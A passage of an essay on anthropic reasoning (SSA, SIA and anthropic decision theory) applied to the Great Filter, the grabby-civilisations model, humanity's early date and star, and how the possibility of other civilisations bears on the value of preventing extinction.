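| SSA, adding later civilisations | 500,000 : 1 | 99.98% |
| SSA, adding clever animals | 500,000 : 1 | 99.98% |
| SIA | 1,000,000 : 1 | 99.99% |

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace examined SSA, SIA and FNC and concluded that we should expect a greater risk of extinction if we are confident that one of them is right. She recognised that SSA can give other results, depending on the details. The first row of the table shows an important exception, in which someone who accepts SSA and chooses that row's reference class has no reason to change their mind.

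### How much trust the update deserves

SIA leads to the presumptuous philosopher's absurd-looking confidence, and anyone who rejects SIA for that reason can reject Grace's argument too. But the argument still carries some weight for anyone who is unsure about SIA. If you gave SIA a 10% chance of being right and otherwise used SSA with the narrow class, the weighted average of the two answers would raise the probability of a late filter from 1% to about 11%.

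*SIA won't doom you* objects that the result depends on which worlds you compare. Imagine two early-filter worlds and two late-filter worlds, all equally likely. In each pair, one world has N species at our stage and the other has 2N. SIA gives the 2N world in each pair twice the weight of the N world, but the probability of a late filter stays at 50%.

Grace replied that this works only because the example makes large early-filter worlds as likely as small late-filter ones. For worlds of any given size, SIA favours the late filter. Her reply seems right, because there is no obvious reason for the universe to be larger if intelligence is harder to evolve. An infinite universe is more of a problem for her, because it would contain infinitely many species at our stage under either hypothesis. SIA could then favour the late filter only with a further rule for comparing how densely such species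 occur.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu uses SIA's preference for hypotheses with more observers against Grace's conclusion. Xu points out that a civilisation that fills a galaxy could simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours. Suppose it simulated a trillion times as many such people as would ever live naturally in a galaxy with a late filter. SIA would then favour expansion with simulations over the late filter by a trillion to one.

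The number of simulated people grows as expanding civilisations become more common, but it grows little once they claim nearly all the available resources. SIA therefore favours worlds where p × e is large enough for them to do so, but does not strongly favour any particular division of the difficulty between p and e. Xu concludes that under SIA we should believe we are simulated and have no strong view about late filters in the world outside the simulation.

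This is a good reply to anyone who accepts SIA in one case and ignores it in the other, but it is less reassuring about our own future. If we assume we are not simulated, we exclude simulated people from the comparison, and the late filter is again favoured by a million to one. If we are simulated, simulating an early civilisation would probably take far fewer resources than simulating one that fills a galaxy, so our simulation might end before we could expand.

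### If nobody can expand

A late filter could be harmless, and SIA favors harmless late filters as much as disastrous ones. Suppose you initially assign 89.9% to an early filter, 10% to a physical barrier that prevents all expansion, and 0.1% to near-universal self-destruction. If every suitable planet reaches our stage under the last two hypotheses, but only one in a million does under the first, SIA multiplies the odds of each of the last two relative to an early filter by a million. The barrier then has a probability of about 99%, and self-destruction about 1%.

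If you had instead given the barrier a prior of 0.01% and added the difference to the early filter's prior, the posterior probability of self-destruction would be 91%. The risk we should infer from Grace's argument therefore depends heavily on how plausible we find harmless explanations beforehand. Even if "expansion is impossible" has a small prior, it can receive most of the probability that the update shifts.

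In an example by Olson and Ord that Xu quotes, you hear two equally convincing lectures and conclude that civilisations are equally likely to be able to expand at 10% or at 90% of the speed of light. Slower expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many species at our stage, so under SIA you should be 99.9% sure that expansion is slow. The late-filter argument relies on the same reasoning, though many people would find it a strange way to settle a question about spacecraft.

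### Artificial intelligence as a filter

Bostrom's examples of existential risks include a superintelligent AI with destructive goals. Grace argues in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that an AI that replaced its makers and then spread through space would not explain an empty sky. It would have passed the whole filter, and should be as visible from a distance as any other expanding civilisation. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") quotes Hanson making the same point.

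If expansionist AI commonly replaced species like ours, an empty sky would mean that such species are rare, with most of the filter behind them. Evidence for a strong late filter is therefore evidence against that kind of AI, which becomes very unlikely under SIA. Under SSA, the result depends on whether AIs belong in the reference class. Including them makes a future full of AIs less likely, because so small a share of observers would then live at our stage. If they are left out, AI is more likely to replace us, because fewer humans would live after us.

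This does not show that AI is safe. If the filter is behind us, there may have been nobody else within view to build a dangerous AI, so an empty sky would be no evidence about what our own AI might do. An AI that destroyed its makers and then never spread to other stars could also be a late filter, since we would not expect to see it.

One objection in the discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* is that an AI might expand so fast that nobody could see it coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, it would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years and arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure. Most species would see an empty sky until shortly before it reached them. The AI would also keep new species from evolving wherever it went. If such AIs were common, most species that saw an empty sky would have evolved early, before the AIs had taken much of the space.

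## Have we appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe?

If expanding civilisations will one day stop new species from arising, any species that evolves undisturbed has to do so early, and we do seem to have evolved early. We live in the first 0.1% of the 10,000 Gyr or so for which stars will shine. The Sun's lifetime is also only about 10 Gyr, whereas most stars are M dwarfs, which last far longer. Surveys have found plenty of Earth-sized planets orbiting M dwarfs at distances where water could be liquid.

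In *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016) calculated how odd this is by estimating how much life there should be at each date. They combined the rate of star formation with the range of stellar masses and lifetimes, and assumed that every star is equally likely to have a habitable planet and every such planet equally likely to have life. If only stars close to the Sun's mass can host life, the amount of life peaks now. If all stars can, it peaks about 10 trillion years from now, around stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass, and at most 0.1% of the total amount of life comes before today.

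This method weights each planet by how long its star shines, so a planet whose star lasts 10,000 Gyr counts a thousand times as much as one whose star lasts 10 Gyr. That makes sense if a planet's chance of producing observers keeps growing with time. But if intelligence always evolved about 4.5 Gyr after a star formed, and only once per planet, the extra time would make no difference. Galaxies should run out of gas for new stars in some tens of Gyr, so most species would appear before then or soon after, and our date would be unremarkable.

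### What hard steps add

The more hard steps intelligence requires, the more the length of a planet's habitable window matters. A planet's chance of completing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the length of that window. A planet habitable for 1,000 Gyr is therefore 200 times as likely to succeed as one habitable for 5 Gyr if there is one hard step, and 8 million times as likely if there are three, as long as success remains improbable on both.

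Hanson and colleagues used this power law to estimate when technological species should appear. For each date t, they added up the contributions of stars born at every earlier date b:

arrivals at t ∝ sum over b of [stars born at b] × [share of planets that last at least t − b] × (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹

They assumed that the formation of suitable stars peaks 12 Gyr after the Big Bang, because stellar explosions made galaxies more dangerous earlier on. They also capped how long any planet can stay habitable, and varied this cap from 5 Gyr to 20,000 Gyr. The table gives the share of all species that should have arrived by today.

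| Hard steps | Longest habitable window | Share of species arriving by today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Gyr | Under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | Under 10% |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | Under 8.4%, or under 12.4% if larger stars are favoured |
| 2 or more | Over 1,000 Gyr | Under 1% |

Weighting each star by the cube of its mass favours larger stars, so a star half as heavy as the Sun counts one-eighth as much. This makes our date look only slightly less early, because the power law gives long-lived planets such a large advantage. Hanson and colleagues conclude that our date would be ordinary only if small stars were excluded almost entirely.

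They regard limits of 10 to 20 Gyr as very restrictive. However, Kipping reports that geologists mostly estimate that a planet like Earth can support observers for around 5 to 10 Gyr. If a planet needs active geology to keep its climate stable, the first row of the table may be the most realistic. We would then be in the first tenth of all species, which is early but hardly needs a special explanation. Our early appearance is very puzzling only if some planets stay suitable for hundreds of Gyr.

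### If small stars have no observers

Loeb and colleagues suggested that planets around small stars may be hostile to life. Young M dwarfs flare violently and emit a lot of ultraviolet light, which could strip a planet of its atmosphere. In *Solar Hegemony* (2026), Kipping tested whether this could explain both why we appeared so early and why we orbit the Sun rather than a small star. He compared this explanation with the idea that planets stop being suitable for new observers after a fixed time, however long their stars last.

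He simulated a million stars, each with a random birth date and mass. A star could host observers if its mass was above some critical value, it had shone steadily for at least 3 Gyr, and neither the star nor its planet had reached the end of its life. For each critical mass and time limit, he calculated the probability that a random observer would live at our date around a star of the Sun's mass.

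A critical mass explained our date and our star 1,597 times as well as luck did. A time limit alone could explain our date but not our star, so it did about 49 times as well as luck but 33 times worse than a critical mass. The lower limit on the critical mass depends on how long planets stay suitable.

| How long planets stay suitable for observers | Critical mass, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
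| 10 Gyr | Above 0.34 solar masses |
| Unknown, from 4.5 to 10,000 Gyr | Above 0.45 solar masses |
| As long as the star lasts | Above 0.59 solar masses |

Kipping prefers the first row because it fits the geological estimates. It rules out about two-thirds of all stars, but not the largest M dwarfs, which have about 0.6 times the Sun's mass. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, likewise suggests that the cut-off may be not far below the Sun's mass. The two possible reasons he mentions are that planets of small stars tend to keep one side always facing the star, and that the starlight may be too red for photosynthesis.

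Astronomers are beginning to get direct evidence about planets around small stars. The James Webb Space Telescope's observations of the two innermost planets of TRAPPIST-1, a very small M dwarf, are consistent with their having no atmosphere. Its results for a planet further out, at a more promising distance, are inconclusive. If astronomers found oxygen together with methane on planets like these, small stars would probably have life, and it would be harder to explain why we appeared so early. Life around small stars might still never produce observers, but Kipping thinks any explanation for that would be somewhat contrived.

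The factor of 1,597 also depends on how you reason about your own existence. Under SIA, Kipping's evidence against inhabited M dwarfs disappears, as the Doomsday argument does, because observers around M dwarfs would not change the number of people who see what we see. Kipping recognises that a strong prior in favour of populous universes could overwhelm his result, but objects that people with such priors are practically immune to data.

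### What our star can tell us

Brewer and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion with full indexical conditioning. They compare M dwarfs with G-type stars, the class that includes the Sun. If N_G and N_M are the numbers of observers who ever live around each type, the likelihood of finding ourselves around a G-type star is:

N_G / (N_G + N_M)

If M dwarfs had 1,000 times as many observers as G-type stars, the chance of our orbiting a G-type star like the Sun would be about 1 in 1,000. If the numbers were equal, the chance would be 1 in 2, half what it would be if M dwarfs had no observers. So the fact that we orbit a G-type star is strong evidence that M dwarfs don't have the vast majority of observers, but it doesn't show whether they have any.

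The N's are numbers of individuals, so we might live around a G-type star because civilisations there are more populous. If each had 1,000 times as many people as a civilisation around an M dwarf, then M dwarfs could have 1,000 times as many civilisations and we would still have an even chance of living around a G-type star.

Brewer and colleagues then add our date. Let f_G(t) be the probability density of dates at which observers around G-type stars live. The likelihood becomes:

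N_G × f_G(13.8 Gyr) / (N_G + N_M)

This formula does not include the dates at which observers live around M dwarfs, so nearly all of those observers could live thousands of Gyr from now, provided there are not too many of them in total. Our date would be weak evidence against this only if we thought the same processes set the pace of evolution around M dwarfs and stars like the Sun. Our date is normal for stars like the Sun, since Loeb and colleagues found that habitable planets around them are most common at about the present. On this account, explaining why we are so early mostly means explaining why we don't live around an M dwarf.

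### A deadline set by grabby civilisations

Hanson and colleagues offer another explanation that does not require small stars to be barren. Late species may be missing because other civilisations will have taken all the space before those species can evolve. Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the space it holds and stops others from arising there. A "quiet" civilisation fails to do at least one of these things.

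Hanson and colleagues' model has only three parameters, k, n and s. Grabby civilisations appear at random places. If no other civilisation has already taken a given small volume, the chance that one has appeared there by time t is (t/k)ⁿ. Each then expands at the same speed s until it meets a neighbour. To simulate this, they scattered possible starting points through space and time, and deleted every one that an earlier civilisation would already have reached.

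Hanson and his coauthors estimate the power n from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, with 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. They estimate the timescale k from our own date, which they treat as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. This method works even if humanity never becomes grabby. They compare it to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which you can do without jumping.

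Hanson and colleagues estimate how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. Such civilisations should hold a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical new one begins, and most of those in view would look larger than the full Moon. We are likely to see none only if they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that set out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with our seeing no grabby civilisations, and they infer a speed of more than half the speed of light.

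Under these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants, if they expanded, would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. These figures assume the model is right. The model fits the date we appeared, but this isn't evidence for it, because k can be adjusted to fit almost any date.

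Quiet civilisations could be much more common than grabby ones, but only if very few of them ever become grabby. The table assumes six hard steps, expansion at close to the speed of light, and quiet civilisations that last a million years.

| To expect one other quiet civilisation | The chance that each becomes grabby must be below about |
|---|---|
| Active where and when light now reaching us set out | 1 in 1,000 |
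| At any time so far in our galaxy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 1 in 10 million |

At half the speed of light, the chances could be four to eight times higher. If species like ours typically have a 10% chance of becoming grabby, we should expect only about 0.001 other civilisations in our galaxy's whole history. So anyone who expects to find a living neighbour by radio should think humanity has almost no chance of spreading across the universe. This is another form of the trade-off in the Great Filter argument.

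### Why everyone would be first

In a universe like this, nearly every species at our stage would find itself the first in its neighbourhood. It could not have evolved in space that a grabby civilisation already held, and it would probably not yet see any approaching. Quiet civilisations would be too sparse for one to be nearby, unless their chance of becoming grabby was tiny.

Being first would then tell us very little about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The same is true in the region model if the first species keeps others from arising. The evidence about difficulty comes from when we appeared. If expanding civilisations arose easily, they would probably have filled our part of the universe before humans evolved.

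*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* calculates how strong this evidence is without assuming any hard steps or visible changes. In its model, each galaxy has a constant chance per unit of time of starting an expansion, and the places it reaches stop producing observers. If expansion at a tenth of the speed of light became possible 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, half the universe would be filled by now if one galaxy in a million had started one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

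The share of the universe already full is:

1 − e^(−Kλ)

λ is the rate at which expansions start, and K depends on their speed and how long they have had to spread. Raising λ tenfold takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full, so only a narrow range of rates would leave it partly filled today. If expansion is possible and lasting, λ must be within or below that range, unless we live in one of the last gaps. This is good evidence that aggressive expansion has been extremely rare, but that could be because intelligence is hard to evolve or because expanding afterwards is hard.

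### Comparing the two explanations

Hanson and colleagues object that the first explanation assumes observers can arise only by a path much like Earth's, whereas a deadline would apply to every kind of life. Flares or a permanently dark side may be bad for land animals, but they would matter much less on a planet covered by a deep ocean, and many planets seem to have one.

This is a fair objection to the claim that M dwarfs can't have intelligent life, but it is weaker for technological species. Without dry land and fire, it is hard to see how a species would learn to smelt metal, let alone build electronics. A small star's planets also may not need to be completely barren for intelligence to be unlikely there. In a discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, one commenter pointed out that these planets may receive less usable energy and support less life. If that slows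 each hard step, the reduction in rate is raised to the same power as the increase in available time. A planet that lasts 100 times as long but completes each step at a hundredth of the rate therefore has no better overall chance than a planet like Earth.

A deadline does not easily explain why we orbit a star like the Sun rather than an M dwarf. Kipping tested a simple version, in which no observers can arise anywhere after some cosmic date. His figures imply that it explains our date and star together about 69 times worse than a critical mass does. This may overstate the problem, because his test includes many possible deadlines far in the future. If the deadline is close to the present, the long future of M dwarfs no longer counts, and only their greater number makes our star surprising. About a quarter of stars are not M dwarfs, and about 5% live no longer than the Sun. Our star would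 then be a coincidence of between 1 in 4 and 1 in 20, depending on how narrowly we define a star like ours.

The Sun's age is also a problem for the deadline explanation. The Sun formed 9.2 Gyr after the Big Bang, but if intelligence takes many hard steps to evolve, most intelligent species that have appeared by now should come from older stars, where evolution has had more time. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets can last more than about 20 Gyr and there were more than about four hard steps, fewer than 10% of those species should have stars as young as ours. They suggest that there were few hard steps, or that life completed some of them around an older star before travelling here.

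Both explanations could be true, since grabby civilisations could exist in a universe where M dwarfs are barren. But if M dwarfs are barren and planets stay habitable for only about 10 Gyr, we hardly need a deadline to explain why we appeared so early. I think the first explanation is better supported, because it explains why we orbit a star like the Sun as well as why we appeared when we did, and astronomers can check it by studying nearby planets.

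### Whether expansion would be visible

The estimate of the expansion speed assumes that we could see grabby civilisations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) disputes this, arguing that once a civilisation has AI and robots that can run industry in space without help, it could spread through small probes, archives and automated factories. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would carry about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for such a civilisation. These probes would produce little waste heat, so if civilisations expand this way, an empty sky is much weaker evidence that none are expanding.

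The damage to the grabby model depends on what the probes do when they arrive. If they stop new civilisations from arising, there is still a deadline, but we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which grabby civilisations change how their space looks too subtly for us to have noticed. Expansion could then be slower, and astronomers might find the borders as long circular arcs across the sky. But if quiet probes leave living planets alone, as Ivliev expects, there is no deadline and our early date remains unexplained.

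Ivliev expects that even a civilisation that expanded quietly would have left some artefacts in or near the Solar System. He concludes that no old civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us. Hardly anyone has searched for such artefacts, so this is less certain than the absence of galaxies rebuilt on a large scale.

### The deadline under SSA and SIA

The grabby model also relies on treating the date we appeared as a random draw. Tristan Cook examined this assumption in a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, and he repeats the analysis under SSA, SIA and a decision-based approach.

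The choice between SSA and SIA matters a great deal. For example, two possible universes might have produced equally many species like ours by today. In the first, nobody ever expands, and the species that have arisen so far are only 1% of all that will ever arise. In the second, grabby civilisations will soon fill the remaining space, so the species that have arisen so far are half of the total. Under SSA, with everyone at our stage in the reference class, the date of our arrival favours the second universe by 50 to 1. Under SIA, the odds return to 1 to 1.

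SIA can still favour grabby civilisations, but for a different reason. In the model of *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, if the number of species like ours rises in proportion to λ, the rate at which expansions start, SIA gives the most weight to Kλ = 1. At that value, expanding civilisations have already filled about 63% of the universe. This result comes from the same balance that Neal found between easier evolution and interference from other species. If the chance of becoming grabby can also vary, SIA favours having as many quiet civilisations as possible for each grabby one. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which leads back to Grace's late filter and a poor outlook for our expansion.

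Even under SSA, the 50 to 1 ratio depends on who is in the reference class. The argument has the same structure as the Doomsday argument, because it infers from our early position that few species like ours will come later. If the class includes only species that exist now, as Whitmire prefers, nobody in it is early, so a deadline has nothing to explain. If it also includes the members of grabby civilisations, who might outnumber everyone at our stage by a million to one, our position is far more surprising in the second universe than in the first. The deadline gains support only if the class includes future species at our stage but excludes the civilisations that some of them become.

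## How should we act if we do not know whether we are first?

SSA and SIA lead to different estimates of how crowded the universe is, and nobody has settled which is right. Some of our choices depend on the answer. For example, our extinction might be a smaller loss than it seems if other civilisations would fill the space we left empty. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, looks for the right decision directly, without first working out what we should believe given that we exist.

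### Buying a coupon

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person in a sealed room if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate rooms if the coin lands tails. You wake up in one of these rooms, and the machine offers you a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Under SSA, with the people in the rooms as the reference class, the probability of tails is 1/2. Under SIA it is 2/3, because twice as many people are in your position after tails.

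Anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses a probability of 1/2, the same as an outsider's. But if there is a second person, they think exactly as you do and will make the same choice, so you should choose as if for both of you. How much this matters depends on what you value. The table gives the gain from buying at £x, where you are A and B is the other person the machine might create.

| Outcome | Probability | Gain in total welfare | Gain in average welfare | Gain if A cares only about A |
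|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only A exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only B exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 or −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Highest price worth paying** | | **£2/3** | **£1/2** | **£2/3 or £1/2** |

Someone who values total welfare counts both purchases made after tails. At a price of £x, they expect to gain ½(2 − 2x) − ½x, which is positive at any price below £2/3. A believer in SIA would pay the same, because they consider tails twice as likely as heads and a 2/3 chance of £1 is worth £2/3. Someone who values average welfare gets no benefit from the second purchase, so they act like a believer in SSA.

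Selfishness is ambiguous here. If only B exists, A may not count B's loss as her own, which gives £2/3. Or she may regard B as herself because their minds are the same, which gives £1/2.

The averaging buyer's price also depends on how many other people she cares about. It rises from 50p to about 65p with ten bystanders, and approaches 67p with a very large number. Armstrong compares this to the reference-class problem in SSA. Under ADT, choosing whose welfare to count replaces choosing which group of observers to count yourself among.

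ADT also makes the presumptuous philosopher look less strange. If he values total welfare, he will still bet at enormous odds that he lives in the more populous universe, even if he thinks it no more likely than the other, because if he is right, an enormous number of his copies win the same bet. A philosopher who cares only about his own winnings would bet at even odds.

Someone who values average welfare would seem to accept doomsday reasoning even if she thought an early end for humanity was no more likely than a late one. Suppose humanity is equally likely to end after 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and she can have a coupon that pays £1 if the larger number live, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Both coupons are equally likely to pay, but she should consider the second about 500 times as valuable, because it can pay when fewer people live, and £1 then raises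 the average more.

### Whose choices are linked

Identical people will choose alike, but we cannot assume that members of different species will. Armstrong therefore defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make choices that make it true. For example, two identical people who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they believe they will choose differently, they will both act on that belief in the same way and prove it false. An agent who follows ADT accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do the same.

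Armstrong doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal theory of rational choice. When agents differ, they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and the theory is incomplete without a fair way to settle the disagreement.

Combining ADT's linked choices with SIA counts the same fact twice. In the coupon case, you would give tails a probability of 2/3 and also count two purchases, so you would pay up to 80p. The philosopher Briggs described a way to exploit someone who reasons like this. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. She then sleeps, and wakes once if the coin landed heads or twice if it landed tails, with no memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can stake $20 to win $5 if the coin landed tails. With a few cents added in her favour, her reasoning leads her to accept every bet, and she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

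*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that this is no reason to give up SIA. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which takes into account what your choice indicates about other people's choices.) Beauty could commit on Sunday to refusing the later bets. If she has not, she thinks tails more likely when she wakes, and she no longer has the point of view she had on Sunday. The essay also objects that what we believe about the world should not depend on whether we are selfish or which theory of choice we prefer. This is a good defence of SIA as a theory of belief, but whenever Beauty cannot commit in advance, it leaves her with a predictable loss that ADT avoids.

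### Planning for a crowded universe

In 2019 the researcher Lukas Finnveden used this approach to estimate how common we should assume other civilisations are. He assumed that we value total welfare and that our choices are linked to those of our exact copies, who should exist elsewhere if the universe is large enough.

A simplified version compares three possibilities for the 10²² stars we can observe. If one star in 10¹⁰ produced a civilisation, there would be about 10¹² civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. If one star in 10²⁰ did, there would be about 100, and we might well have seen none. If one in 10³⁰ did, we would almost certainly be alone. Seeing no other civilisations gives us little reason to choose between the last two possibilities. But in the second case there would be 10¹⁰ times as many copies of us as in the third, so our decisions would matter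 10¹⁰ times as much.

For the full estimate, let f be the chance that an Earth-like planet produces a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. Finnveden multiplied three uncertain factors to get f:

- **Life begins.** He used the same very wide curve as Sandberg and colleagues, but centred it on one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets instead of one per planet.
- **Life leads to a civilisation.** He gave equal probability to every factor of ten between 0.001 and 1.
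- **The civilisation spreads between galaxies.** He gave equal probability to every factor of ten between 0.0001 and 1.

He then estimated how many planets could have sent someone here by now. He assumed that civilisations typically take about 4.55 Gyr to evolve, and that their probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and regain their speed every 300 million years. Adding up the planets that formed early enough and close enough gave N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶. The chance that none of them sent anyone is (1 − f)ᴺ, or about e^(−fN). For any given chance of spreading, the number of copies of us is proportional to f. The weight that each value of f should have in our decisions is therefore:

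prior probability of f × f × e^(−fN)

If the prior is roughly flat across the relevant orders of magnitude, this weight is greatest near f = 1/N, where we should have expected about one visitor. Neal's formula peaks there for the same reason. Finnveden's median for f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, which implies about 0.7 expected visitors. His pessimism about the origin of life hardly affects this result. Centring the curve on one origin per planet moves the median only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷, because the other two terms rule out nearly everything outside a narrow range.

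Finnveden simulated how civilisations would spread until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang, when few new planets will be forming. At the median value of f, probes leaving Earth now would be the first to reach only 0.5% of the space accessible to them. This share is much larger at smaller values of f, and its weighted average over all values is about 5%. If we did not take that 5%, other civilisations would eventually take 64% of it, and the remaining 36% would stay empty.

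Most changes to the assumptions do not alter these shares much. In our absence, others would take 49% of our space if planets formed early and civilisations evolved quickly, and 81% if both happened late. Finnveden was fairly confident only that the figure is between 30% and 95%.

Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk reaches a similar result with a model that includes hard steps and grabby civilisations. He weights each possible world by its prior probability, the number of copies of us in it that go on to expand, and the resources each copy would control. Someone who values total welfare should plan for about 40 grabby civilisations in a volume as large as the one we could affect, and only 0.2% of the weight goes to worlds where we are alone in the observable universe. For someone who values average welfare, worlds where we are alone get 89% of the weight with Cook's middle prior,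 because a civilisation has more influence over the average when there are few others.

Contact between civilisations could reverse either result. If civilisations are likely to fight over everything within reach and waste much of it, someone who values total welfare should plan as if there were no others. If they are likely to trade on very good terms, someone who values average welfare should plan as if there were many others.

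### Why a late filter changes little

Finnveden left out the possibility that fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 ever spreads. This omission should make little difference to decisions about the distant future, even though Grace's argument makes a strong late filter very likely under SIA. A late filter means that there are more copies of us but each has less influence, and these two effects roughly cancel. The two worlds used earlier to explain Grace's argument illustrate this.

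| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 99% | 1% |
| Species at our stage per million planets | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that each one expands | Nearly 1 | 1 in a million |
| Expanding civilisations that the linked choice shapes | 1 | 1 |
| **Weight in the decision** | **99%** | **1%** |

So we should plan for the long term much as we would have before hearing Grace's argument. Someone who accepts SIA but ignores linked choices reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. She is 99.99% sure that the filter is late, but her actions matter a million times more if it is early, so the early filter still gets 99 times as much weight in her decisions as the late one. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* had already suggested that an early filter might remain important for this reason, even though the more plausible anthropic theories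 count against it.

The effects don't cancel for benefits unrelated to expansion. If you care only about people alive today, a million species at our stage can together do a million times as much good as one, so the late-filter world matters most.

They would also fail to cancel if some precaution could add a full percentage point to every species' chance of expanding. In the late-filter world, a million species would take it, and about 10,000 more would expand. But if such a simple precaution existed, earlier species should have found it too, and the sky would probably not be empty. So a late filter that explains the empty sky must be one that ordinary precautions rarely overcome.

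### What human survival adds

If others would fill some of our space, the value of preventing human extinction depends on what they would do with it. Let s be the amount of space we would get, v the value of a human-descended civilisation per unit of space, and a the value of the civilisations that would replace it. If q is the share of our space that others would otherwise take, then on Finnveden's model the value of our surviving to settle it is:

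s × (v − qa)

The table compares this with the value of survival if nobody else would ever use the space. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* derives the 84% from Cook's results.

| Value of other civilisations | If others would take 64% | If others would take 84% |
|---|---|---|
| As good as ours | 36% | 16% |
| Half as good | 68% | 58% |
| Neither good nor bad | 100% | 100% |
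| As bad as ours is good | 164% | 184% |

Replacement doesn't reduce the value of improving a human-descended civilisation, since the improvement applies to all the space it holds. If other civilisations are as good as ours, Finnveden's 64% implies that such improvements are about 2.8 times as important, compared with survival, as they would be in an otherwise empty universe. He counts aligning artificial intelligence with human values as such an improvement, because an AI that escaped human control would probably settle space as well.

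Someone who expects all civilisations to do more harm than good could still see human expansion as an improvement if it displaced a worse civilisation. With q at 64%, the others would have to do more than about 1.6 times as much net harm as we would.

We have very little evidence about how good other civilisations would be. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives some weight to the principle of mediocrity, which suggests that they would be about as good as ours. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that space settled by aliens, by another species from Earth or by an uncontrolled AI could be worse in expectation than space settled by our descendants. Finnveden notes that humans are more likely than aliens to share your values because you are human, though civilisations might come to want similar things. With so little evidence,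 it seems reasonable to guess that the answer lies somewhere between the first two rows of the table.

If humans died out but left the biosphere intact, another technological species could also evolve on Earth, which should stay habitable for another billion years or so. Our extinction might then only delay the settlement of space, even if no other civilisation were within reach. However, some stars would burn out during the delay, so a later civilisation could not use everything that we could have.

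### Where the estimate could fail

Carl Shulman, replying to Finnveden, thought the prior for colonisation was too pessimistic because it gives a civilisation only about a 10% chance of spreading, on average. Finnveden agreed that the average was too low, but said the prior was also too optimistic because it ruled out much smaller chances. Neither error should change the estimate of f much, because if civilisations are ten times as likely to spread, they must be ten times rarer to explain the empty sky. Shulman accepted the rough size of the result but not the exact figures, and added that much of what we could achieve might still come from worlds where we never meet anyone.

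Armstrong pointed out that ADT and SIA don't always agree, even for someone who values total welfare. Suppose one planet in 1,000 is exactly like Earth. Either that planet is certain to produce a technological species and the others never do, or each of the 1,000 has a 50% chance. SIA favours the first possibility by 2 to 1, because it makes a species in our exact situation twice as likely. Under ADT, the second could matter up to 500 times as much, because it contains about 500 species, and the choices of those that reason as we do would be linked to ours even if they evolved on very different planets. Finnveden counted only exact copies, so he may have given too little weight to universes with many species.

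The assumption that choices are linked matters far more than either of these points. If you count only what your own decision causes, copies elsewhere are irrelevant and the unweighted probabilities apply again. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* calculates that others would then take at most 1% of our space under Finnveden's prior, or at most 50% under Cook's. Under Finnveden's prior, preventing extinction would keep at least 99% of its value even if the others were as good as we are.

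The essay suggests that people who are unsure whether choices are linked should mostly act as if they are, because much more is at stake if they are linked. It concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous. Like the presumptuous philosopher's argument, it lets a huge number of copies outweigh any ordinary doubt, and it needs a way to compare the stakes under two different theories of choice. Someone who gave the 1% and the 64% equal weight would expect others to take about a third of our space. If those others were as good as we are, our survival would keep about two-thirds of its value.

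An infinite universe also causes trouble for total welfare. ADT can still work there if how much any outcome can matter to you is limited. But if total welfare is infinite whatever we do, we cannot increase it. Finnveden extends the advice for large finite universes to infinite ones and hopes that philosophers will find a justification. Cook warns that some of the proposed solutions look more like averaging welfare than adding it up, which would favour planning for a universe with nobody else in it.
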